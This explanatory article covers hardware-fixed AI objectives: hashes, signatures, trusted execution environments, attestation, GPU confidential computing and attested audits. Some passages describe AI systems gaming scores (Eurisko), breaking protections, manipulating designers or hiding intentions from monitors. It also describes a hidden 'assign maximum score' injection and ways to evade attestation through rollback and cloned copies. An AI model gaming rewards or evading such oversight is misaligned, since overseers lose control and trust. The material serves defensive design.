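# Fixing AI objectives in hardware: what tamper-resistant designs guarantee and what they cannot

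## What can be fixed in hardware, and who might try to change it

The code and data that steer an artificial intelligence (AI) system are normally stored in ordinary computer files, and anyone who can write to those files can change what the system does. Some designs move part of this material into protected hardware: a sealed region of a processor, memory that can be written only once, or the wiring of a chip. The aim is a committed objective, meaning a goal, instruction, rule, reward function or model fixed so that named parties cannot change it, or cannot do so without being noticed.

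A hospital might want such a commitment from the supplier of a diagnostic model, as assurance that it is still running the model it tested last year. States that sign a treaty on AI might want it from each other, and some researchers have wanted it as protection against the AI system itself. How much the hardware achieves in each case depends on what it holds fixed and who is trying to change it.

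### Origins of the idea

The best-known version comes from fiction. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Laws of Robotics* dates Isaac Asimov's First Law, that a robot may not injure a human being or let one come to harm through inaction, to the story "Liar!" (May 1941), and the full set of three laws to "Runaround" (March 1942). The other two laws require obedience and self-preservation, in that order of priority. In the stories, the makers build the laws into the circuits of the robot's brain so that it physically cannot break them. Clarke (1993), in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, read the stories as a thought experiment in engineering and found that most of the trouble in them comes from the meaning of words. In a late novel, the robots realise that their designers determine what even the First Law means, because the designers define "human being". Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical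 Consequences of Automation*, raised a related worry that a real machine playing a war game by badly chosen rules for victory may win on points and lose everything its owners care about.

Eurisko, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built in the late 1970s, was an early example of a working program with a protected goal. It applied rules of thumb to look for discoveries, scored each rule for usefulness, and could rewrite the rules. One rule reached almost the maximum score of 999 by adding its name to the list of discoverers whenever a promising conjecture appeared. Because the rules had access to all of Eurisko's code, which would have included any safeguard, Lenat set aside a small body of protected code that the rest of the system could not modify.

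*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) is a book-length study of how to build an AI that stays benevolent while it improves itself. Yudkowsky granted that sealing off code had worked for Eurisko and would probably work in the early stages of any AI, but he rejected it as a long-term answer because a maturing AI would need to improve its own goal system. He proposed instead a ban based on the AI's own knowledge of the danger, which would loosen as the AI learned to predict which changes would be catastrophic. He also objected more broadly to piling up safeguards against an AI that has already gone wrong: "If the AI stops wanting to be Friendly, you've already lost." In *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* (2014), Yampolskiy reached a similar conclusion about reward functions that designers hide, encrypt or hardwire. He expected these protections to hold for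 systems below human ability but to backfire in far more capable ones, which might break the protection, get a third party to break it, or put pressure on the designers. These forecasts rest on argument, and both of the historical machine cases that Yampolskiy describes come from Eurisko.

### How a model is trained and run

Eurisko's rules were readable, but most of what steers a current AI system is not, because the system is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic whose results depend on a very large set of numbers called weights. The weights start out random. The training program feeds in an example (for a language model, a stretch of text with the next word held back), measures how far the network's output is from the right answer, and calculates whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the error. It then adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error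 before moving to the next example. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) uses Meta's Llama 3 as a typical case. Meta trained the model on 16,000 specialised processors, and its 405 billion weights take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each.

Developers usually add a further training stage, in which they score the model's answers or attempts at tasks with a reward function and adjust the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The reward function may be a few lines of code that check whether a task succeeded, or a second model that imitates human ratings.

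The weights usually don't change when the finished model runs. A program feeds text into the network, which computes a probability for each possible next fragment of text. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. To make an agent, developers connect this loop to tools such as a web browser or a payment service and feed the results back in as text. The system prompt is text that whoever deploys the model places before everything the user types. The network receives it as input, just as it receives the user's words and the tool results, so the system prompt influences the output but can't guarantee that the model will follow it.

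A hash is a short fingerprint that a standard procedure computes from a file, and it makes it easier to check whether someone has altered the file, even one of 810 gigabytes. The widely used SHA-256 procedure produces a hash of 256 bits, or 64 characters, for a file of any size. The same file always gives the same hash, and in practice any change to the file changes the hash. Different files with the same hash must exist, because there are more possible files than hashes, but finding a second file to match a given hash by trial and error would take around 2^256 attempts. A hash doesn't show whether a change matters, because correcting a spelling mistake in a prompt alters the hash as thoroughly as removing a spending limit does.

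A digital signature links a file to its signer. The signer keeps a secret number, the private key, and publishes a matching public key. Software combines the file's hash with the private key to produce the signature, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature belongs to that exact file. Many devices already use signatures to check their firmware, the low-level code that operates the hardware. Petrie and Aarne explain that a device with "secure boot" runs only firmware that the manufacturer has signed.

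Hash and signature checks have two weaknesses that lead designers to use hardware. First, an adversary who can replace both the file and the reference hash or public key used to check it can defeat the check, so the reference must be stored where the adversary cannot write. Second, signatures do not expire on their own. If a firm signed a limit of 500 dollars in December and a limit of 200 dollars in January, the December file still passes. Devices with rollback protection therefore refuse any version numbered below a value stored in secure memory. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) addresses the same problem for digital licences that allow a chip a set amount of computation. In its scheme, the chip checks the licence's signature against a public key in memory that the chip's owner cannot modify. The chip also rejects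 any licence with a lower number than the last one used, and compares the device number on the licence with its own so that one licence cannot serve many chips.

### Five things that people call the objective

Suppose a firm uses an AI agent to book and pay couriers, and wants to fix in hardware a spending limit of 200 dollars per delivery. The firm could put the limit in any of five places, and writers on AI use the word "objective" for all of them.

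The objective could be part of the reward function used in training, such as ten points for each parcel that arrives on time and minus a hundred for any delivery that costs too much. Fixing the reward function then means that nobody can alter the scoring code or its numbers during training, so the same rule shapes the agent throughout. Once training ends, the scoring code usually plays no further part, and the firm deploys a file of weights that contains no copy of the rule.

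Some agents hold their goal as an explicit formula instead. A planner of this kind predicts the possible outcomes of each available action and picks the action with the highest expected utility. For an action *a*, this is the sum of P(*s* | *a*) × U(*s*) over all outcomes *s*, where P is the predicted probability of the outcome and U, the utility function, gives its value. The firm might set U to the value of the delivery minus its cost if the cost is 200 dollars or less, and to minus one million otherwise. Fixing U directly affects the agent's choices because the planner uses the formula at every step. But the formula only penalizes overspending and doesn't rule it out. A one-in-100,000 chance of overspending lowers expected utility by only about ten points, so the planner will accept that chance for a gain of eleven. Fixing U also leaves the predictions unfixed, so a planner that wrongly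 expects a fee of 150 dollars will book a courier who charges 300. Agents built on language models rarely contain a separate formula like this.

More often the limit is a sentence in the system prompt, or a clause in a longer specification that describes how the model should behave. Fixing the text ensures that the same words reach the model on every run, but the model still has to interpret them. It must decide, for example, whether a refundable deposit counts as spending, or whether the agent may split one shipment into two deliveries at 150 dollars each. The same problem arises in an Asimov story that Clarke discusses, where a robot obeys an order to pull a bar "firmly" and wrecks the control mechanism, because a firm pull for a robot is far stronger than the human had in mind.

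Fixing the weights preserves the model that the firm tested, including whatever tendency to respect spending limits it learned in training and any flaws in that tendency. The tendency is spread over billions of weights, so nobody can point to one that contains the figure 200. The operator can also raise the limit to 2,000 dollars in a new prompt without changing the model.

The last possibility is to put the rule outside the model in a guardrail, a separate program or model that checks the agent's inputs, outputs or actions. Here it would be a payment program that keeps a running total for each delivery and blocks any charge that would take the total past 200 dollars. It works the same way whatever the prompt contains and however the weights have changed. But it only checks payments that pass through it, so an agent that accepts a courier's offer to send the bill next month avoids the limit,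 perhaps without intending to.

A claim that some device "locks the AI's goal" could refer to any of these, and which one it locks matters in practice. If only the weights are locked, an operator may be able to make the agent spend more by adding a sentence to the prompt. Locking only the prompt still lets a developer train new weights that follow it less closely. The payment rule looks like the best thing to lock for this narrow limit, because a simple program can measure spending against 200 dollars. No comparable program exists for an instruction such as "treat our customers fairly", so a firm that wants to lock that in has to use the prompt, the weights or the training.

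### Who might try to change it

A threat model is a statement of who the adversary is, what they can reach and what they want. Chip security has traditionally protected a machine's owner and the owner's secrets from other people. O'Gara and colleagues, who study hardware that reports or limits AI training, point out that when a chip checks compliance with rules, its users may be the attackers, with the machine in their own building and time to work on it. A delivery firm that has promised a client it will respect a spending limit, and would profit from breaking it, could be an attacker in the same way.

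| Adversary | What they can reach | Class of design intended to stop them |
|---|---|---|
| Outside intruder | Whatever a software flaw or stolen password opens, such as prompts, settings and weights | Signed files, secure boot, keys in a separate protected chip |
| Operator of the machine (a cloud company or the firm's own administrators) | Operating system, memory, storage, and the program that starts the agent | Trusted execution environment, a part of a processor that isolates a program from the rest of the machine |
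| Developer of the model | Training code, reward function, weights, updates, often the signing key | Published hashes, write-once memory, updates that need several parties' approval |
| Someone holding the device | The chip, its wiring and its power supply, with tools and time | Models or rules built into circuits, write-once memory, enclosures that resist or reveal opening |
| Chip maker or its suppliers | Design files, the factory, and the key or code on which all later checks depend | Open designs and independent inspection; little that the chip does for itself |
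| The AI system | Its inputs and tools, any file or machine its permissions or a software flaw open, and the people it deals with | Reward functions or rules stored beyond its reach, guardrails on separate hardware, write-once logs |
| Accidental fault | Any stored bit or running calculation | Error-correcting memory, repeated calculation, hash checks |

A machine's operator already has the administrative access that an intruder would have to gain. Passwords and file permissions do not stop administrators, who set them, and trusted execution environments are designed to address this problem. The developer poses a different threat, because whoever holds the signing key can issue an update that raises the limit, and every signature check will accept it. To prevent this, the design must either require more than one party to sign an update or allow no updates at all. A firm that allows no updates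 also loses the ability to correct its own mistakes.

Adversaries also differ in how much they will spend and how much they want to avoid discovery. O'Gara and colleagues adopt an earlier scheme with three settings. In a minimally adversarial setting, attackers spend little and are very averse to exposure. In a covert setting, they will commit substantial resources but still want to avoid exposure. In an open setting, they spend heavily and do not care whether they are discovered.

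Petrie and Aarne, who propose attaching rule-checking processors to AI chips, assume that companies under domestic regulation would tamper with them in secret. They argue that fear of whistleblowers would keep the conspiracy small, and that any physical tampering would have to be hard to spot or limited to a few devices that the company could report as lost. They cite the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which dozens of employees took part in technical changes that let cars pass tests they should have failed. A state secretly cheating on a treaty might use hundreds of specialists, while one openly breaking it might use thousands and could work out a routine for disabling the hardware in machine after machine. These head counts are Petrie and Aarne's own judgement.

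The number of devices an adversary must compromise matters as much as the adversary's budget. Petrie and Aarne note that stealing a secret may take one compromised device, while escaping a limit on computation may mean modifying thousands or even millions of chips. Hardware that makes each attack slow and expensive is a real obstacle to an attacker who must modify that many chips. It helps the delivery firm's client much less, because one altered machine is enough to overspend.

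Adversaries in the supply chain are even harder to defend against. Every later check relies on a root of trust, a key or piece of code inside the chip, and a manufacturer that plants a flaw there can produce hardware that passes every test its buyers know how to run. Under a treaty, the states subject to inspection may also help design the inspection equipment. Petrie and Aarne describe a state that influences the design of a secure enclosure to make it vulnerable to one particular kind of laser attack, and they concede that such weaknesses may be very hard to guard against with confidence.

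The AI system usually lacks physical access, so it acts through software and people. Yampolskiy notes that a capable machine might alter not only its reward function but also its sensors, memory or program, or manipulate the humans in charge. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) suggest a possible motive in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, where an advanced system might rewrite its goals to improve its bargaining position. For hardware design, though, motive matters less than which parts of the machine the system can write to. Eurisko's rules had no motive, yet one of them corrupted the scores until Lenat moved the relevant code out of reach.

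Hardware faults can occur without an attacker. Petrie and Aarne report that the Llama 3 training run suffered 466 interruptions in 54 days, and that Meta traced 78 per cent of the unexpected ones to confirmed hardware problems. Those failures were easy to notice because they stopped the work. A silent fault is worse for a committed objective. If a computer stores the limit of 200 dollars as a binary number and stray radiation flips the bit that stands for 1,024, the limit becomes 1,224 dollars. A hash check would catch the change, provided it runs before the agent next pays a bill.

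### Prevention, detection and proof

Preventing a change means making it impossible or too expensive, and detecting one means making sure it leaves a trace. Proof is a stricter standard because it must convince someone who has no access to the machine and no reason to trust its owner. The delivery firm could prevent changes to its spending limit by burning the limit into fuses that no one can reset. It could instead detect changes by keeping the limit in a file and comparing the file's hash with a reference every morning, but a dishonest employee who raised the limit at noon could then overspend until the next morning's check.

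Engineers distinguish several kinds of physical protection. O'Gara and colleagues call a measure tamper-proof if it makes tampering impossible within the capabilities and budget of any relevant attacker, and tamper-resistant if it raises the cost beyond the means of some of them. A tamper-evident measure lets an inspector notice an attack quickly and cheaply but does not prevent it. A tamper-respondent measure reacts to an attack, for instance by deleting keys when someone opens the enclosure. Under these definitions, even "tamper-proof" depends on which attackers are considered relevant, so a box that is tamper-proof against a delivery firm may still be vulnerable to a state.

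The degree of tamper protection needed depends on whether the commitment concerns the past or the future. For verifying what an AI developer has already done, Petrie and Aarne consider tamper evidence sufficient, as long as nobody could tamper with a large number of devices unnoticed. Commitments about future use need stronger protection, because an owner who no longer cares about being caught can break the seal and keep using the chip. They therefore want the enclosure to disable the chip permanently before an attacker can bypass the rules or extract the keys. The drawback is false alarms. If each chip had one every ten years, a cluster of 16,000 chips would have more than four a day.

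Yudkowsky's 2001 book contains an unusually thorough design for detection, which he called a flight recorder. The AI would run on hardware whose behaviour is fully determined by its inputs, and a write-once store would log every input and the clock tick at which it arrived. Investigators could then reconstruct the exact state of the system at any past moment. He wanted the log secure against the AI above all, but also against the people on site. An AI that had formed a plan to hide its intentions would have to fool both existing analysis tools and any invented later. A full replay could also show that not even a flipped bit had disturbed the system's development, but it would take as much computing as the AI had ever used. Yudkowsky thought the recorder would reduce anxiety far more than it reduced risk.

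Proving claims about a system is different from protecting it, and *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) classifies the two separately. "Security" covers the protection of AI components from unauthorised access, use or tampering, while "verification" covers the ability of developers or outsiders to check claims about a system. The paper lists open problems under both headings, including anti-tamper hardware and models that resist modification.

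The delivery firm's fuses may hold the limit perfectly, but a client across town still has only the firm's word that they exist. The firm could send the client the limit file and publish the hash, and the client could confirm that the two match. That shows only which file the firm sent, and the machine in the depot may be running a different one. The machine therefore has to report what it actually loaded, in a form that its owner cannot forge. A trusted execution environment does this by attestation, a statement that the hardware signs.

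## How a trusted execution environment proves which program ran

A trusted execution environment (TEE) isolates a program from the rest of the machine and records what it loaded before it signs anything. Without this isolation, the operator could change the program after the TEE signed a statement about it, which would make the statement worthless. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains how this works in AMD's server processors. Intel's equivalent, TDX, follows the same principles, and most of the description below also applies to it, though Intel uses different terms.

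### Isolating the program from the operator

A cloud company usually runs many customers' systems on one computer, each in its own virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. A program called the hypervisor creates the virtual machines and divides memory and processor time among them. It can normally read and rewrite everything inside them. AMD's design assumes that the hypervisor is hostile.

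The AMD Secure Processor, a small separate processor on the chip, generates a random encryption key for each virtual machine and passes it directly to the circuits that control memory. Data is readable inside the main processor, but these circuits encrypt it before it goes to the memory chips. The hypervisor never holds the key, so an operator who copies the virtual machine's memory gets only encrypted data.

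Encryption alone does not stop an operator from tampering with data it cannot read. Suppose the delivery firm's payment program has recorded 180 dollars of spending on one delivery. An operator who copied the encrypted block of memory when the total was zero could put the old block back, and the program would decrypt it and read zero. Earlier AMD versions had no defence against this. SEV-SNP adds a table that records which virtual machine owns each block of memory, the address where the block belongs and whether the virtual machine has accepted it. The processor stops the hypervisor from writing to a block that belongs to a virtual machine. If the hypervisor reassigns the block, the hardware clears the acceptance mark. The program's next read then raises an error instead of returning the old total, and the virtual machine should shut itself down.

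### Measuring what was loaded

The Secure Processor hashes the contents of a new virtual machine before the machine starts, so the program never has to report its own fingerprint. The result is a single running hash called the measurement. It begins at a fixed value m(0), and each component updates it:

m(i+1) = H(m(i) || component i)

Here H is the hash function and || joins two pieces of data end to end. Each value depends on all the earlier ones, so the final measurement depends on every component and the order in which they were loaded. An operator who loads a tampered component cannot hide it by loading something else afterwards, because that would require finding data that hashes to a chosen value.

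AMD's version works through the initial memory block by block, combining the running hash with a hash of each block's contents and with the block's address, type and access permissions. In a typical launch, the measurement covers the firmware, the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system), a small initial file system, the kernel's start-up options and the processor's starting state.

Anyone checking the measurement has to know what value to expect, and the most reliable way to find it is to build the program from its source code and calculate the hash. The build must be reproducible, because a timestamp inside the finished file or a slightly different library version changes the hash. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide by a security company and an AI developer, suggests two alternatives. The checker can use analysis tools to compare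 the finished program with its source, or rely on a third party that has already done such checks.

### One exchange, step by step

Suppose the delivery firm runs its payment program in a virtual machine of this kind, rented from a cloud company, with the 200-dollar limit written into the code. The client has built the same code and calculated a measurement that begins 9c41. The client now wants to see how the program handles a charge above the limit.

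1. The client picks a fresh random number *n* and sends it with the question *x*: "Delivery 118, charge of 230 dollars: pay or refuse?"
2. The program compares 230 with 200 and produces the answer *r*, "refuse".
3. The program computes *d* = H(*x*, *r*), a hash of the question and answer together, and asks the Secure Processor for a report. It can add 64 bytes of its own, which *n* and *d* fill exactly at 32 bytes each.
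4. The Secure Processor writes a report of about one kilobyte. The report contains the measurement from launch, the firmware version, settings such as whether debugging is on, and the program's 64 bytes. The Secure Processor signs all of it.
5. The firm passes the answer and the report to the client.

The client first checks the signing key. The chip derives this key from its firmware version and a secret that AMD sets in fuses during manufacture. AMD vouches for the matching public key through a chain of certificates, in which AMD's root key signs an intermediate key, which signs the chip's key. The client checks each signature in the chain, starting from its own trusted copy of the root key. It then checks AMD's list of revoked keys and verifies the report's signature.

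A valid signature proves only that a genuine AMD chip wrote the report, so the client still has to check the contents. It confirms that the full measurement, which begins 9c41, matches the value the client expects, that the firmware is recent enough, and that debugging is off. It also confirms that the report contains the *n* it just sent, and that hashing its question with the answer it received gives *d*. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) uses the same *d* to tie an AI agent's answer to a known safety check.

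Suppose the firm changes one line, from "if total > 200, refuse" to "if total > 2000, refuse", and restarts the machine. The program now answers "pay" to the same question. The block of memory that holds the line has a different hash, so the running hash differs from that point on and the final measurement begins, say, e07b. The chip signs this measurement as usual. The certificates, the signature, *n* and *d* all pass the client's checks, but the client rejects the answer because the measurement should begin 9c41.

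The firm could try to hide the change in other ways, and each one fails a different check.

| What the firm does | Check that fails |
|---|---|
| Replaces e07b with 9c41 in the signed report | Signature on the report |
| Signs the edited report with a key of its own | Certificate chain to AMD |
| Sends an old report from the original program | Random number *n* |
| Runs the original program but changes "refuse" to "pay" on the way to the client | Hash *d* |
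| Runs the original program with debugging on, so that it can alter the total | Debugging setting |

In this exchange, the client discovers the altered program only after it has run, and by then it may have paid a courier. With an optional AMD safeguard, the owner of a virtual machine signs the expected measurement in advance, and the chip blocks any launch that does not match it. Another option is to withhold something the program needs. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a key server that releases a decryption key only to a program with a valid report. If the firm's bank ran such a server for the payment password, the altered program could start but could not pay anyone. The bank would have to control the server's settings itself, since anyone who can edit the release policy can give any program the key.

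### The guarantee is conditional

If a report passes, the client can conclude that this output came from this program on this input, but only if the chip, its firmware and its signing key are sound. The client also has to assume that nobody has broken the hash function or the signature scheme, which is a much safer assumption.

The chip signs 64 bytes without checking that they match the real question and answer. The client can believe *d* only because the measurement identifies a program whose source code computes *d* from the real question and answer. If a bug in the payment program lets an attacker take it over while it is running, the attacker can request a report with any *d*. The measurement will still begin 9c41, because the chip calculated it at launch. The guarantee is therefore conditional on the program as well as the hardware, and it is weaker when the program is complicated.

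The attestation report also doesn't show that the program is any good. Asad and colleagues write that a measurement identifies a program but doesn't describe its behaviour, and that a chip will accurately report the measurement of a program with a back door in it. A client that cannot see the source code learns only that the program is the same one that ran last week, which may still be useful to a hospital that tested it then.

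### What a valid report leaves open

The measurement doesn't cover anything the virtual machine loads after launch. If the firm moves its limit from the code to a settings file on disk, the measurement stays the same whether the file contains 200 or 2,000. Model weights are usually left out too, because they are far too large to be part of the initial image. To cover such files, the measured program can hash each one before using it and either refuse a wrong hash or include the hash in its reports. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), for example, describes a system that hashes the weights once at startup and refers to that hash in every later proof.

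A TEE also cannot keep a program running, because the hypervisor controls processor time and can stop a virtual machine at any point. Whether the spending limit still holds after that depends on how the firm connected the program to its bank. If every payment needs the program's approval, turning the program off halts all spending and the limit holds. If payments go through unless the program blocks them, the operator can get past the limit by turning the program off.

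#### Restored state

A program that keeps a running total must preserve it across restarts. It does this by encrypting its state with a key that only the TEE can recover and storing the file on the operator's disk, which is called sealing. The operator can't edit the file but can keep old copies. Suppose the program approves 150 dollars for delivery 118 and saves that total. The operator then restarts it with a copy from the morning, when the total was zero, and the program approves another 150. The firm has spent 300 dollars despite a limit of 200, and every report was valid. AMD's table of memory blocks does not prevent this, because it protects a running machine's memory, not files on a disk.

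*Chimera* (2026), which deals with groups of computers that vote to agree on shared records, gives the example of a machine that votes, returns to an earlier state and votes again. A common remedy is to protect the saved state from rollback with a counter that can only go up. The program also needs rollback protection. *On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments* (2026) describes how an attacker could reinstall an old version with a known flaw to reach the data that version had sealed. A key server that still accepts the measurement of a retired program has the same weakness.

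#### Duplicate copies

Counters may not stop an operator from running two copies of the program at once. If each copy starts from a total of zero and receives a charge of 150 dollars, both approve, because neither has a record of the other's charge. Briongos, Karame and colleagues (2026), in *The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications*, examined 72 proposed systems built on SGX, another Intel TEE. They found that roughly 20 per cent were vulnerable to cloning, including some whose counters did protect them against an operator restoring an earlier state.

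A host can also start many identical instances on one machine and keep whichever output it prefers, as *ODYSSEY* (2026) points out. This is a particular problem with language models because they usually pick each fragment of text partly at random. An operator could ask 50 copies whether a disputed charge is reasonable and, if only one approves, forward that approval with a report that passes every check. The chip has correctly reported what that copy did, but the client never learns about the other 49. For a spending limit, the simplest defence may be to keep the running total somewhere the firm does not control, such as at the bank.

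These difficulties multiply when an agent relies on several machines. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) describes a request that passes from a user to a coordinating program, then to specialist agents and then to tool servers, each of which may run in a different TEE. Current attestation connects one verifier to one TEE. Suppose the coordinator has checked an agent and the agent has checked a tool server. Whether the user can rely on the tool server depends on what each of them checked and what authority it had to vouch for others. The survey found no complete method for combining attestation reports from several TEEs.

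### Extending the protection to GPUs

Large models run mostly on graphics processing units (GPUs), specialised processors that do a neural network's arithmetic. These are separate from the main processor, or CPU, so encrypting the CPU's memory does not protect weights and prompts once they reach a GPU. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two solutions. The first, which they say is not airtight, allows only the CPU's TEE to access an ordinary GPU, but data travels between the two unencrypted. The second uses a GPU with its own TEE, which Nvidia has offered since the H100.

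When one of these Nvidia GPUs starts in confidential mode, it isolates its memory from the operator and disables the tools programmers use to inspect running code. It sets up an encrypted connection with the CPU's TEE and can sign a report on its condition. In machines with several GPUs, the traffic over the cables and switches between them also needs protection, and Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation encrypts it. *C8s* (Asad, McClurg and Andrade, 2026) explains that the GPU must be paired with a CPU that supports confidential computing, and that attestation still starts with the CPU.

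The verifier then has two reports, one from the CPU and one from the GPU, and needs to know that they describe the same machine. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) presents Omega, a system that solves this by filling the free space in the CPU's report with the user's random number, a hash of the GPU's report and a hash of an encryption key, so that one signature covers all three. The user can then send questions over a connection that only the measured machine can decrypt. After each task, Omega issues another report covering the input, the user's policy, the result and the earlier measurements of the model and data.

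GPU attestation has the same limitation as the CPU's launch measurement. Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) note in *WarpGuard* that existing methods check a GPU program when it loads and guarantee little about what happens while it runs. They reproduced an attack in which oversized input overwrites part of a GPU program's memory and makes the program run instructions the attacker chose, which a check at loading time cannot detect. They also describe an attacker who replaces a robot's obstacle detector with another of the robot's approved models that mostly outputs "no obstacle". Their monitoring system detects such attacks, but they tested it on a small robotics board and it assumes that the operating system can be trusted, so it does not apply directly to a rented server.

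### What the protection costs in speed

Encrypting all this traffic takes time, and a firm will hesitate to use a TEE that makes its model much slower. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same workloads with and without protection on one server with eight Nvidia B200 GPUs and Intel TDX. The figures below give the loss in output speed when models answer requests and the increase in time per training step. A token is a fragment of text, usually a short word or part of one.

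| Workload | Setting | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, 1 GPU | Standard serving software, 16 to 64 requests at once | 34–39% |
| Nemotron-3-Super-120B, 1 GPU | Software cannot overlap copying and computing, with or without protection | 1.7–2.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, 1 GPU | Modified serving software, 1 to 32 requests at once | Within measurement noise |
| MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion weights), 4 GPUs | 32 requests at once, 1,024 tokens in and 2,048 out | 1.5% |
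| MiniMax-M2.7, 8 GPUs | Same | 2.8–3.6% |
| MiniMax-M2.7, 8 GPUs | Same, but only 256 tokens out | 14.4% |
| Training, 41 billion weights, 8 GPUs | 16-bit numbers | 13% |
| Training, 41 billion weights, 8 GPUs | 8-bit numbers | 24% |

A trusted execution environment hardly slows the arithmetic inside the GPU. The delays arise when the GPU communicates with the rest of the computer. For example, every command the CPU sends to the GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer. In a test with a 9-billion-weight model, ordinary serving software sent about 185 commands for each step of text generation, which added about 2.3 milliseconds to a step that otherwise took 4.5. Bundling the commands removes most of this delay.

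The large slowdown in the table's first row has another cause. Confidential mode makes the GPU wait while each finished token is copied back to the CPU, whereas serving software normally does this copying while the GPU works on the next token. Asad and Grunseid moved the copying to a separate worker process, and the slowdown on a single GPU fell below one per cent. Encryption of the links between GPUs is harder to avoid. It reduces their speed by 10 to 18 per cent, which affects training most because the GPUs exchange data constantly.

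Asad and Grunseid report that confidential inference reduces performance by "about 1-3%" when the software is properly configured. Their measurements support that figure for long answers, but a service that gives short replies, or that runs the serving software with its default settings, should expect a much larger loss. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which develops confidential-computing products. They tested a single machine, did not count the time for attestation or for starting the virtual machine, and did not examine whether the protection is secure.

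### Whom the user still has to trust

Every TEE replaces trust in many people with trust in a few, and the main commercial designs differ in who those few are.

| | Intel TDX | AMD SEV-SNP | AWS Nitro Enclaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificates lead back to | Intel | AMD | Amazon Web Services (AWS) |
| Hypervisor | Untrusted | Untrusted | Trusted, and supplied by AWS |
| Whoever physically hosts the running machine | Trusted not to attack the hardware | Trusted not to attack the hardware | AWS itself |

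With TDX or SEV-SNP, a customer does not have to trust the cloud company's software or administrators, but must trust the chip maker to be honest and competent. Nitro does not offer that separation, because AWS provides the hypervisor, the signing authority and the building. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list a flaw in the hypervisor among the ways someone could forge a Nitro report. AWS says it designed Nitro to give its own staff no access to customers' systems. It has put this promise in its terms of service, and a security firm has reviewed the claim. These assurances are of little use to a customer who fears AWS, but they might satisfy the delivery firm's client, who worries that the firm will cheat, since AWS has no reason to help it do so.

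All three designs give limited protection against whoever has physical possession of the running machine. According to Asad and colleagues, SEV-SNP is secure only if the physical host does not tap the memory connections, disturb the power supply or open the chip. Researchers have broken current TEEs with physical attacks such as TEE.Fail. *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, a guide from the American policy research institute RAND, repeats a vendor's claim that hardware enclaves "are tamper-proof against physical access", which is wrong for server chips. In most clouds, the company that hosts the hardware also runs the hypervisor, so a customer who uses a TEE because it distrusts the hypervisor's operator must still trust that company not to attack the hardware.

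The location of the machine therefore matters as much as the make of its chip. If the delivery firm keeps the server in its own depot, the client has to trust the firm not to attack the hardware, even though the firm has a motive to raise the limit. A server in an independent data centre gives the client much better evidence, provided that the data centre keeps the firm's engineers away from the running machine.

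## Proving which model, test or safeguard was used

An attestation report identifies the program that a machine loaded, but customers of AI services usually want to know something more specific. For example, a hospital wants to know that the model reading its scans is the one that passed last year's test, and the delivery firm's client wants to know that a spending rule was applied to a payment. A TEE can support such claims if the measured program hashes the model, the prompt, the test questions or whatever else the claim concerns, and includes the hashes in the signed report.

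### This model and this prompt produced this answer

The simplest claim concerns a single answer. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* describes a system for people who want to run a language model over private data without showing the data to each other or to the machine's operator. For each answer, the system signs a statement of this form:

σ = Sign(H(π, c, w, r), n)

Here π is the system prompt, c is a signed record of the inputs, w is a signed record of the model's weights, r is the answer, and n is a random number that the verifier chose.

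Suppose the delivery firm's system prompt contains the sentence "Never spend more than 200 dollars on one delivery." If the firm changes 200 to 2,000, or swaps the model for a cheaper one, the hash changes and the client's check fails. The client can calculate the correct prompt hash from the text, but it needs a reference hash for the weights from the model's developer. A successful check proves that the model received the sentence, but not that the model followed it.

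Many firms keep their system prompts secret, so outsiders cannot calculate the hash. The paper assumes that the owner publishes a hash of the secret prompt in advance, and the verifier checks that the signed hash matches. If the prompt is short or predictable, the owner should add a random number before hashing it, because otherwise anyone could test guesses against the published hash. A match proves only that the prompt hasn't changed since the owner published the hash, so the delivery firm's client still can't tell whether the prompt contains the spending limit.

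These signatures add little running time. In tests with models of 7 to 9 billion weights, hashing the weights took about a minute at startup. In the simplest of the paper's three applications, hardware reports then added 0.07 to 0.13 per cent to the running time. The system can reduce this to about 0.005 per cent by creating a signing key inside the TEE, having the hardware attest to that key once, and signing every later answer with it.

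*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) applies the idea to a public agency that uses a model to help score research proposals. The agency wants to hide its scoring rubric so that applicants can't tailor their proposals to the model, while an applicant who appeals wants evidence that the agency used the declared model and rubric. Bicakci's design produces a signed bundle linking the model, rubric, submission and scores.

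The bundle contains one hash of the original submission and another of the cleaned text that the model reads. Applicants might hide instructions such as "assign maximum score" in white text, so software first extracts the visible text and records anything suspicious. This cleaning happens outside the TEE, so an auditor would have to repeat it to confirm that the software hadn't removed a paragraph that helped the applicant. Bicakci states that attestation cannot show that the evaluation was fair or scientifically correct.

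### This model obtained this score

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a rule for scoring the answers. When a developer publishes a benchmark score, outsiders usually have to trust that the developer ran the test properly and that customers get the model that was tested. They can't easily repeat the test, because the developer wants to keep the weights secret and an auditor wants to keep the questions secret so that nobody can train a model on them.

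Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use TEEs to keep both secrets. Their protocol has three stages.

1. **Preparation.** This optional stage compresses the model. A TEE creates an encryption key and attests to it, and the developer sends the model encrypted so that only this TEE can read it. The TEE compresses the model, hashes the original and the compressed copy, and publishes a signed statement that one came from the other.
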